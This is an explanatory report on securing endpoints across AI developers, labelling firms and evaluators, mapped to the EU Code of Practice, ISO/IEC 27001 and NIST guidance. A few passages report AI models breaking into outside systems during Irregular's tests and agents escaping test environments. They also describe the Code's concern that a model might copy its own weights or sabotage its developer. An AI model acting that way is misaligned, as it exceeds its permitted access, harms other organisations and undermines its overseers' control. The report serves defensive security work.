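# Endpoint security standards in multi-party AI development and how they map to ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST guidance

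## Endpoints, the organisations that share them, and the standards that apply

Endpoint security protects the devices, called endpoints, that people use to reach an organisation's information. Most endpoints are laptops and phones. Cloud workstations, which are rented data-centre computers that people operate remotely, are also endpoints, as are devices running software that acts for a person, such as a coding agent that works under an engineer's account. In AI development, the information includes source code, training data, credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

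The access an infected laptop provides is usually more valuable to an attacker than the files on its disk. Its user has already logged in to other systems, and malware running in that user's session can do much of what the user can do. In May 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into TanStack, a common open-source software library, and the code infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the intruders got into a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and stole some credentials. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications, so the company replaced them and told all its Mac users to update. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software, and its account does not mention model weights. How far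 an intruder gets depends on what the user may open, so malware on the laptop of a researcher who has permission to download weights could use that permission too.

### How organisations protect a device

Device management software lets an organisation set, check and enforce a device's settings remotely, and a device under its control is called a managed device. Management helps only once the device has received the right settings. The two OpenAI devices belonged to the company's corporate environment but lacked a newer configuration, still being rolled out in phases, that would have blocked the infected download. In 2023, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a guide to managing phones and tablets centrally (SP 800-124, Revision 2). The guide excludes laptops because the security controls available for them are quite different, so anyone who reads a rule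 about "mobile devices" needs to check whether the term includes laptops.

Disk encryption scrambles a device's storage so that nobody can read it without the key. It protects the data on a lost or stolen laptop, but it does not stop malware from reading that data once the user has logged in.

Patching means installing updates that close known flaws. For software engineers, updating promptly carries a risk, because the newest version of a package may be malicious. One of the settings OpenAI was rolling out, minimumReleaseAge, stops the package manager (the tool that downloads software components) from installing any version that has not been public for a set time. An engineer's laptop therefore needs separate rules for installing security fixes quickly and delaying brand-new package versions.

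Allowlisting lets only approved software run. It suits a laptop used for rating chatbot answers in a browser far better than one an engineer uses to build new programs all day.

EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software that records activity on a device, raises alerts and can cut the device off from the network. It can detect an intruder whom the other measures failed to keep out. It is also the most intrusive of the five measures, because the activity it records on a laptop is largely the user's own.

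A device's posture is its security state at a given moment, including whether encryption is on, patches are current and EDR is running. In its 2016 guide to remote work (SP 800-46, Revision 2), NIST advises organisations to assume that devices used outside their premises will become infected, and suggests checking a device's posture before granting it access. Somebody must have the authority to install the necessary software and read the results, and this is complicated in AI development.

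### The parties and their devices

The developer trains the model and decides who may use it before release. It usually rents computing power from a cloud provider, which gives attackers a second way into the developer's machines. Attackers used this route against Fireworks, a company that supplies AI systems and tools to other businesses, in October 2026, and well-secured laptops at Fireworks would not have closed it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines and, a day later, used the provider to reach the company's development machines and run a workload of their own there.

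A labelling firm supplies people who write, rate or correct the examples used to train a model. Mercor, a large supplier of training data, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. One breach at such a firm can expose several competing developers. Mercor confirmed a breach in spring 2026, after attackers planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim.

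Contractors are people or firms who do some of the developer's work for a fee, often inside its systems. Outside evaluators test models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Like a labelling firm, one evaluator can work for several developers. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, described tests that the evaluator Irregular ran for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which the models broke into real outside systems. In Anthropic's case, a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the test machines open to the internet. Both companies had a part in the set-up, and neither caught the open connection in time. The same failure can occur with staff laptops when two organisations share responsibility for setting them up.

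The leak of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies, shows how outside access can go wrong. In April 2026 a small group on Discord reportedly gained access on the day the model was announced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that they guessed the model's location from details leaked in the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. The leak seems to have required weaknesses at both suppliers. Both reports, which rely on Bloomberg's account, describe a misused login rather than an infected laptop, and encryption and patching do little to stop someone who is entitled to log in.

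Who owns the device settles much of what a developer can do about it. There are four cases:

- **The developer's own device**, in an employee's hands. The developer can set it, check it and take it back.
- **A device the developer lends** to a supplier's worker. The developer keeps technical control, though the person using it answers to another employer.
- **A supplier's company device.** It may be well managed, but the supplier does the managing, and the developer sees only what the supplier agrees to show.
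- **A worker's personal device**, which quite possibly nobody manages.

NIST's remote-work guide sorts devices by whether the organisation, a third party or the user controls them. By that classification, a lent laptop counts as one of the developer's own devices, wherever it is. NIST notes that a company may have agreements requiring the owners of devices outside its control to secure them, but that those agreements "generally cannot be automatically enforced". It suggests giving different devices different levels of access. Company-owned computers might reach many resources, personal and third-party computers a limited set, and personal phones only one or two low-risk services such as webmail. For especially risky work, an organisation may require devices that it has issued and secured itself.

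Legislation can also prevent a company from inspecting personal devices, even to verify their security, according to the certification body DQS. Workers may object too. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a class action alleges Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Whatever the court decides, labellers may have good reason to withhold the information a developer wants as proof that their laptops are secure.

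### The documents that set the rules

Six general security documents, none of them specific to AI, recur in contracts and audits. The security rules for AI developers apply in addition to these.

**ISO/IEC 27001:2022** is a certifiable management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain jointly. An organisation that adopts it runs an information security management system, which means it assesses its risks, chooses safeguards, checks whether they work and corrects them. Each safeguard is called a control, and Annex A of the standard lists 93 of them, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. The organisation records which controls it applies or excludes, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability, and its certificate covers a stated scope of people, places, systems and devices.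 The control most relevant to a laptop is A.8.1, user endpoint devices. O'Reilly's *ISO 27001 Controls* gives it as a single sentence requiring the organisation to protect information that such devices store, process or make accessible. That is broad enough to cover a model the user can only reach over the network, but it doesn't specify techniques such as encryption or EDR. Certification is voluntary, and independent certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. According to ISO, accreditation independently confirms that a certification body is competent.

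**ISO/IEC 27002:2022**, from the same two organisations, gives guidance on those controls. ISMS.online's *What is ISO 27002?* explains that organisations cannot be certified against it alone. It expands on the single sentence in A.8.1 with points that a company's device policy should consider, which according to DQS include updates, storage encryption, malware protection, limits on installing software, and the ability to disable or wipe a device remotely. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021), counts any network-connected hardware as an "endpoint device", including printers and smart meters, so the word "user" in A.8.1 narrows the term considerably. The draft also counts contractors as an organisation's personnel if they work under its direction. A contractor who takes daily instructions from the developer is therefore part of the developer's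 personnel, but a labeller who takes them from the labelling firm probably is not.

**NIST SP 800-53**, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue from which an organisation selects the controls its systems need. Its 20 control families range from access control to supply chain risk management. NIST made a minor update, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, while private companies can use whichever parts they choose. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

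**The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0**, which NIST (2024) wrote for organisations of any size or sector, describes outcomes under six headings (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them. For instance, one outcome is that an organisation understands and monitors the risks its suppliers pose, which it could do with a questionnaire, an audit or live data from the suppliers' devices. An executive order makes the CSF mandatory for US federal agencies, and some companies require it of their suppliers, but most users adopt it by choice. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NIST offers no certificate for the CSF and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity.

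**NIST SP 800-171** contains security requirements for contractors and other organisations outside the US federal government that handle "controlled unclassified information", meaning government information that is sensitive but not classified. NIST drew the requirements largely from SP 800-53. They bind companies mainly through contracts, and being valuable does not by itself bring an AI developer's model weights under them. NIST does not issue certificates of compliance, but the US Department of Defense assesses its contractors against the requirements through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme.

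**SOC 2** is a report by an independent accounting firm that has examined a service company's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that help users assess the risks of outsourcing, according to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*. The service company shares the report with customers and prospects. arc42's *SOC 2* states that the process does not end in a certificate, so a supplier that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is using the word loosely. The customer has to read the report to learn which systems and devices the accountants examined.

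### An invented example

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a new model, which runs on a cloud provider's computers. The developer's employees work on 2,000 managed laptops. A labelling firm supplies training data, and its 400 workers log in to a web page from their own laptops to write and rate answers. An evaluation firm tests the unreleased model from 20 company laptops.

| Laptops | Owner | Who manages them | What they reach |
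|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Developer | Developer | Code, data and credentials; for some staff, weights |
| 400 | Individual labelling workers | Nobody, as a rule | Training data, through a web page |
| 20 | Evaluation firm | Evaluation firm | The unreleased model, without a copy of its weights |

The developer can set and check 2,000 of the 2,420 laptops, or about 83 per cent. That share is a poor measure of risk, because the evaluation firm's 20 laptops all reach an unreleased model. The developer has lent no devices so far. Lending the evaluation firm 20 laptops to replace its own would cost little, though the evaluators might not welcome a client's monitoring software on the machines they use to test that client's model. Lending 400 laptops to labellers, some of whom may stay only a few weeks, would be a much larger undertaking.

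## What AI security rules ask of devices and outside parties

ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST publications serve organisations of every kind, but the European Union also has rules specifically for AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. An appendix lists 25 security objectives, each with a method for meeting it. Many of the objectives concern devices that store or access model weights, which the Code calls model parameters.

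### Whom the EU Code binds

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, though the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced general-purpose models). The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, but the Act still applies to its models.

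These duties fall on the developer. A labelling firm or an evaluator does not take them on by working for a signatory, so the developer has to obtain what it needs from them by contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and have signed, but they signed as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not cover the models that customers train on their machines.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A model that equals the best downloadable one is not exempt. The exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but it is hard to apply. The commitment contains no test for "inferior", and a model may be better than its open rival at programming and worse at biology. Exemptions can also change whenever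 somebody releases a stronger open model, so a closed model that needs full protection this year may need none under the Code next year. Each exemption covers a single version of a model, so it does not exempt a researcher's laptop that can also reach a newer, stronger version.

For every other model, the duties apply throughout its life, including development, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

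### The attackers a developer has to plan for

Each signatory must define a Security Goal that states which attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders as well as non-state outside attackers. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

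This description closely resembles one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, which the Code names as an example of relevant guidance. RAND defined five security levels according to the attacker each can probably withstand, and its "SL" scale has since become common in discussions of AI security:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
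| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state-level attackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same attackers |

The Code does not assign developers an SL number, but its minimum list of attackers most closely matches SL3. Developers must also account for other expected attackers and the model's current and expected capabilities when setting their security goal, so a developer whose models are valuable enough to interest a foreign intelligence service would need a higher goal. The later SL5 standard is named after the scale's highest level.

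Insiders include AI models as well as employees and contractors, because the Code requires protection against a model that copies its own weights out of storage or sabotages its developer's work. This matters on a laptop where a coding agent works under an engineer's account. The Code calls for running models in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit the damage code can do. Sandboxing is hard to reconcile with giving the agent access to everything the engineer can open.

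A developer may replace any of the listed methods with another that achieves the same objective. It must then justify the substitution in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For instance, the Code calls for storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Apple's laptops protect keys with the Secure Enclave instead, so a developer that kept weights on Macs would need to explain why this is as good. The Code also lets developers phase in the measures as a model's capabilities grow.

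### Eight requirements for devices

Eight requirements bear directly on devices. Some apply only where unreleased weights are involved, while others are general.

| Requirement | What the Code specifies | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A secure internal list of every device and location where weights are stored | Devices storing unreleased weights |
| Copying alerts | Access management, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Devices storing unreleased weights |
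| Encryption | At least 256-bit security in storage and transport, with keys on a TPM | Unreleased weights, "as appropriate" |
| Identity and network access | Limits on sharing devices and accounts, multi-factor authentication, 802.1X | General |
| Removable media | Policies on the use of removable media, such as USB drives | General |
| Patching | Regular software updates and patch management | General |
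| Authorised software | Explicit approval of the software that may access weights, with a check at least every six months | Access to unreleased weights |
| Detection | EDR, intrusion detection or both, with a security team watching | All networks and devices |

The registry is meant to account for every copy of the weights, so it would not include a laptop that can reach the weights over a network but does not store them. An attacker could also use such a laptop, so a developer would be wise to keep a second list of the devices that can reach the weights, although the Code does not require one.

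The rule on copying alerts depends on what an "unmanaged device" is, and the Code's glossary doesn't define the term. In the invented example, the evaluation firm manages its 20 laptops well, but the developer does not manage them. Copying weights to one of those laptops should therefore raise an alert if the developer must manage the device, but might not if management by anyone is enough. The stricter reading seems better, because the objective is to prevent unauthorised copying and the developer cannot check settings that it does not control. The two firms could define the term in their contract.

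Encryption with 256-bit security makes guessing the key practically impossible, so an attacker will try to steal the key instead. A TPM makes it much harder for malware to copy the key off the machine. However, disk encryption does not protect data while someone is using it. Samwald and colleagues therefore add that developers should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and use confidential computing where appropriate. Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read.

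None of this stops malware that sends requests as an authorised user. To counter that, the Code calls for developers to harden the interfaces through which people and programs reach unreleased weights, for example by limiting the rate of output. Because weights are very large files, a strict limit can slow a theft from minutes to weeks, which gives the security team time to notice. Developers must also limit how many people can access the weights without these protections.

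802.1X is a technical standard that requires a device or its user to prove their identity before connecting to an office network. It does not protect connections from labellers who work at home over the public internet. For them, the useful measures in the same requirement are multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a zero trust architecture, which checks each request regardless of the network it came from. The limits on sharing accounts would have been relevant to the Mythos leak. Multi-factor authentication is weaker against account sharing, because an account holder willing to share a password can also share the second proof.

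The Code calls for policies on removable media but does not ban it, and it sets no deadline for installing updates. A developer can therefore follow the Code and still delay newly released package versions for a few days, as OpenAI's minimumReleaseAge setting does.

Under the rule on authorised software, only software that the developer has explicitly approved may access the weights. The rule does not require allowlisting on every laptop, so engineers may still run any other program the company permits. This is a sensible compromise, provided that malware cannot impersonate an approved tool.

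The detection requirement has the widest reach and the loosest wording. It calls for EDR "and/or" intrusion detection on "all networks and devices". The common kind of intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack, so it detects little of what happens inside a laptop, yet "and/or" seems to let a developer use such a system alone. It is also unclear whose devices "all" refers to. Taken literally, it would include the personal laptops of the 400 labellers, which is hardly practical. It more naturally means the developer's own devices, which would leave out the suppliers' laptops. The accompanying duty to have a team watch for alerts is clearer and just as important, because alerts only help if someone reads them.

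### Five requirements for outside parties

The Code requires background checks on contractors as well as employees if they have access to unreleased weights or "might reasonably obtain" it. The same applies to anyone who could get into the systems that control this access. An administrator at an outside IT firm might need a check even if they have never opened a model. The Code does not specify who should carry out the checks. Contractors will often check their own staff, and the developer then has to decide whether to accept their assurance that the checks were done.

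Outside evaluators receive more attention. A developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise, an agreement to protect confidential information, and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". Samwald and colleagues do not specify what these protocols should contain. One firm might offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and another a three-page policy, and the developer would have to judge whether either was enough.

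The security of an evaluator's laptops matters more when the evaluator has deeper access to the model. Good testing sometimes requires access to a model's internal calculations, or to a version with most of its safeguards removed. The Code tells developers to consider the security risks of such access and protect the evaluations accordingly. An evaluator's right to adequate access does not override the background checks. For evaluators who study a model after its release, the Code mentions several forms of access, including an online interface, work on the developer's premises and hardware that the developer provides. Lending the evaluation firm 20 laptops would count as providing hardware.

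The same Code that encourages developers to watch their devices closely also bars them from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. EDR on a laptop lent to an evaluator records activity, which could include the tests. The developer would need written permission or would have to set the software to ignore the test material. Excluding that material would create a blind spot that an intruder could use.

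At least every six months, the developer must review which people and software have access to the weights. If the developer relied on this review alone, a contractor who left the day after it could keep a working login for almost six months. Removing access on the day a person leaves is safer, but the developer has to hear about the departure, which the contractor's employer knows about first.

A developer needs independent security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, and then regularly "as appropriate". The developer presumably decides whether its own expertise is adequate, which weakens the requirement. It includes any review reports in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, so that the AI Office can read them.

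The remaining requirement is a secure channel for third parties to report security problems. It costs little and could be useful in shared work, because a labeller or an evaluator may notice a fault on the developer's side before the developer does. For example, someone could use it to report a fault like the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. The channel helps only if suppliers' staff know about it and their contracts do not forbid them to use it.

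These rules largely leave out labelling firms. Their workers normally have no access to weights, so the background checks and six-monthly reviews do not apply to them. The Code does address the risk that someone might tamper with training data through labellers' laptops, but it does so by checking the data for signs of tampering rather than by securing the laptops. This is reasonable where the developer cannot control the devices, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the data. A breach like Mercor's falls mostly outside the commitment, which concerns the theft and unauthorised release of models.

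### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not penalise anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, when it began to enforce them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the AI Office can demand access to a model, require measures that reduce its risks, or have it withdrawn from the market. The Office still prefers to talk to companies about how they comply, and may use these powers where talking is not enough. Models that were already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025 have until August 2027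 to comply (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the Commission chiefly wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and also how much access they give outside evaluators. Both subjects are closely related to the device rules, though the article does not mention any question about laptops. Companies must answer formal requests, and one that repeatedly ignores them risks a fine.

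The cases that have gone furthest concern AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents involving their agents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. This matters for devices too, because the Code's strictest device rules protect weights before release, when much of the work is research. A narrow reading of the Act would make those rules harder to enforce.

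Compliance is also hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. Their examples are computing power and test results, but the argument applies at least as strongly to laptops, because the AI Office learns about a developer's registry or EDR mainly from the developer's own Model Report. It learns about a supplier's devices only if the developer has looked into them.

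### What developers have promised

Developers also publish their own security commitments, which vary widely in their detail about devices. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for its most capable model at the time. It described more than 100 security controls, including software allowlisting on endpoints and a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. Both go beyond the Code's list. Anthropic's policy of that period also required it to document how a model would meet the same standard in a partner's environment, which might have different safeguards. This requirement addresses shared responsibility more directly than anything in the Code's security appendix.

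OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied zero trust principles to endpoints as well as networks, and called for independent auditors to check its security controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year tied the dangerous capabilities a model might acquire to recommended security levels on RAND's scale, but did not prescribe settings for individual devices. A RAND level indicates which attackers a supplier should prepare for, but a rule about allowlisting is more useful to a supplier configuring laptops.

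These texts date from 2025, and a company can revise its own commitments at any time. A supplier's contract should therefore specify the measures the supplier must take, not just refer to the developer's framework.

### The US defence act's section 1513

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, became law on 18 December 2025. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI, and then to amend the department's purchasing rules to require contractors to follow it.

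The section covers any organisation that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department acquires. The protected material includes weights, source code, training data, details of the methods used and the software for evaluating a system's trustworthiness. This is broader than the EU Code, which concentrates on the model itself, but the range of organisations is narrower in one respect because it depends on an agreement with the department. A labelling firm whose only contract is with the developer would not be covered directly, even though its workers' laptops handle protected data. It is unclear whether an evaluator that only tests models would be covered, because testing is not among the four listed activities. Unless the final rules change this, the developer would have to pass the requirements on to such firms by contract.

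The text requires the framework to address insider threats, theft, supply chain risks and continuous monitoring, but does not mention laptops or other user devices. The framework must use existing documents as far as possible and extend existing department schemes such as CMMC. The text names NIST's Special Publication 800 series, which includes SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. Any device requirements in the final framework will therefore probably be familiar to a company that already follows NIST's guidance.

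For the highest tier, the most capable AI systems, Congress wants protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence and military purposes. This is far more than would be needed against ten professionals with €1 million, and seems closer to RAND's upper levels. The section also requires the Secretary to weigh the requirements' benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so the final version could be milder.

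The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two related provisions. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI that the department uses itself. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Developers without a defence contract may find section 6601 more useful.

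Section 1513 gave the department until 16 June 2026 to update Congress on its progress, but that deadline did not by itself oblige contractors to do anything. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the resulting requirements. CMMC started in much the same way, with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department finalised it only in the autumn of 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared.

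## Crosswalks and overlays as ways to tie a requirement to a framework

Suppose the evaluation firm in the invented example holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, while the developer has written its device rules around the EU Code and SP 800-53. The developer needs to know how many of its rules the certificate already covers. A crosswalk can help because it pairs the controls of one framework with those of another. If the certificate doesn't cover all the rules, the developer can write an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of controls to one kind of system, and put it in the firm's contract.

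### How to build a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes how NIST wants people to connect other documents to its own. NIST published the final version in February 2024 as IR 8477. The report criticises the many mappings that record only that two controls are related. A table might pair some standard's "identity governance" control with AC-2 (account management) in SP 800-53 without stating whether the two are equivalent, one is a step towards the other, or they merely overlap. Such a table saves its users a little time, but they still have to read both documents.

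The mapper should therefore begin by writing down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of statement it pairs, which direction it runs in and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence is enough. The developer might write, "Our security team needs to know which of our device rules an evaluator's ISO/IEC 27001 controls would help satisfy."

Scarfone and colleagues say exhaustive mappings are seldom worth the effort. They recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because weak ones would obscure the useful ones. Two items that such a mapping does not link may therefore still be related.

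A crosswalk can map a requirement to a whole SP 800-53 control family, to an individual control, or to one of the enhancements that many controls have. Enhancements are additions to a control, numbered in brackets, so AC-4(9) is the ninth addition to AC-4. Mapping to families is quick but usually less useful than mapping to individual controls. Mapping to every enhancement can take more time than is available.

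Then comes the relationship itself. In NIST's vocabulary a "concept crosswalk" is the barest kind of mapping, which records only that two items are related. A set theory mapping treats each control as a set of demands and gives every pair one of five relations:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both demand the same | Encrypt laptop disks | Laptop storage must be encrypted |
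| Subset of | B demands everything in A, and more | Encrypt laptop disks | Encrypt laptop disks and USB drives |
| Superset of | A demands everything in B, and more | Encrypt laptop disks and USB drives | Encrypt laptop disks |
| Intersects with | They share something, but each also has demands of its own | Encrypt laptop disks and install updates | Install updates and block USB drives |
| No relationship | They share nothing | Encrypt laptop disks | Install updates |

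Each relation also needs a rationale, because two controls can be alike in wording (syntactic), in meaning (semantic) or in the results of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues compare a line about "authorized devices, users and processes" in an older version of the CSF with one about "authorized individuals, processes, and devices" in NIST's Privacy Framework. The two lines only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

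With shared devices, the usual problem is that identically worded rules have different results. Suppose the developer and the evaluation firm both have the rule "Encrypt all company laptops." Each company means its own laptops, so no laptop falls under both rules. A developer should compare device rules by function, asking what each rule would do to a particular laptop.

Set relations work best between two documents of a similar kind. They are awkward when one control states a broad aim and the other a technique, as happens with A.8.1 and disk encryption. For such pairs NIST offers a "supportive" mapping, which records that one item helps to achieve the other, and optionally how:

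- **Example of:** the technique is one way to achieve the aim, and others would do.
- **Integral to:** nobody can achieve the aim without it.
- **Precedes:** it has to come first, although it is not part of the aim. Enrolling a laptop in device management precedes checking its settings remotely.

Disk encryption is an example of meeting A.8.1, since a company could also protect its information by keeping none of it on laptops. A supplier can satisfy a control without using a technique that is labeled only as an example, so the developer should not treat a certificate that includes A.8.1 as proof that the supplier's disks are encrypted.

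Mapping depends on judgement, so Scarfone and colleagues suggest writing down the reason for each pairing and having other experts review a sample before the mapper does the rest. They also suggest looking at each pair from the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relationships the mapper missed.

### The asterisks in NIST's ISO table

NIST publishes a table that pairs SP 800-53 controls with ISO/IEC 27001:2022. NIST says its mappings to other frameworks give only a "general indication" of coverage, and two rows about audit logs show why this caution is necessary.

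AU-3 in SP 800-53 specifies what a log entry must contain, such as what happened, when, where and who was involved. The table pairs it with A.8.15, logging, and adds an asterisk. According to *international information security standards*, a repost of NIST's explanation of an older edition, the asterisk means that the ISO control does not fully satisfy the intent of the NIST control. A.8.15 requires an organisation to produce, store, protect and analyse logs, but does not list the contents of an entry. The asterisk does not show what is missing, so the reader has to compare the two texts.

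AU-5 requires an organisation to alert the right people when logging fails. The table lists "None" for it because no ISO control matches. This is a serious gap on a laptop, because if an attacker switches off the recording software, the log stops and the laptop looks, from a distance, as if nobody is using it. The evaluation firm could hold its certificate without having an alarm for this. It may well have one, but the developer has to ask.

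According to the older explanation, NIST left ISO/IEC 27002 out of its analysis, so the table compares SP 800-53 only with the short sentences in Annex A, not the longer guidance behind them. A supplier that follows that guidance closely may therefore do more than an asterisk indicates. The explanation also notes that some ISO controls match only an enhancement. For example, an ISO control paired only with AC-19(5), which covers encrypting mobile devices, would address that enhancement but not AC-19 itself.

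This puts the table between a bare crosswalk and a set theory mapping. An asterisk shows that the ISO control falls short of the NIST control, but not whether the ISO control also has requirements that the NIST control lacks. A.8.15 and AU-3 intersect in function because A.8.15 also covers storing and analysing logs, which AU-3 does not.

### Coverage depends on the direction

The percentage overlap between two frameworks depends on which one it is measured against. For example, a hypothetical framework N has five requirements: encrypt disks, install updates, keep logs, raise an alarm if logging fails, and test for leaks. Framework I has three: encrypt disks, install updates, and write a device policy. They share two requirements, so a company that meets I has met 40 per cent of N, while a company that meets N has met 67 per cent of I.

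*NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO 27001:2022*, a comparison by the vendor The Art of Service, found that ISO controls provide evidence for 163 of 300 NIST controls (54 per cent), while NIST controls provide evidence for 79 of the 93 ISO controls (85 per cent). The counts of matched controls differ because one broad ISO control can match several narrow NIST ones. When mapping from ISO to NIST, the vendor's reviewers rejected 342 of 536 candidate pairs, or almost two-thirds.

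Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* gives nearly the same figure for one direction, an average of 84.5 per cent. The two figures are close partly by chance, because the methods differed. Open Security Architecture averaged experts' scores for 117 clauses, including clauses about how a company manages security, whereas The Art of Service counted how many of the 93 Annex A controls had any evidence. Still, both estimates suggest that SP 800-53 covers most of ISO/IEC 27001.

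The evaluation firm is in the harder position because it starts from ISO/IEC 27001 and its client asks for SP 800-53. By The Art of Service's count, it would still have 137 NIST controls to address. Even for a company that starts from SP 800-53, the 85 per cent figure may overstate coverage, because it is based on the whole NIST catalogue and most organisations apply only a selection. Percentages also give every control the same weight, even though the absence of AU-5, one control in 300, could hide a theft.

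### Joining two mappings

It is tempting to join mappings together. If a device rule maps to a NIST control, and NIST's table maps that control to an ISO control, the ISO certificate would seem to answer the rule. The conclusion can be completely wrong, as three short rules show:

- **A:** encrypt the disk and keep the key on a security chip.
- **B:** encrypt the disk and restrict what users install.
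- **C:** restrict what users install and block USB drives.

A and B both cover encryption, and B and C both restrict software installation, but A and C have nothing in common. A supplier could therefore comply fully with C and have no encrypted disks.

Whether a chain holds depends on its links:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
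| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They share something |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

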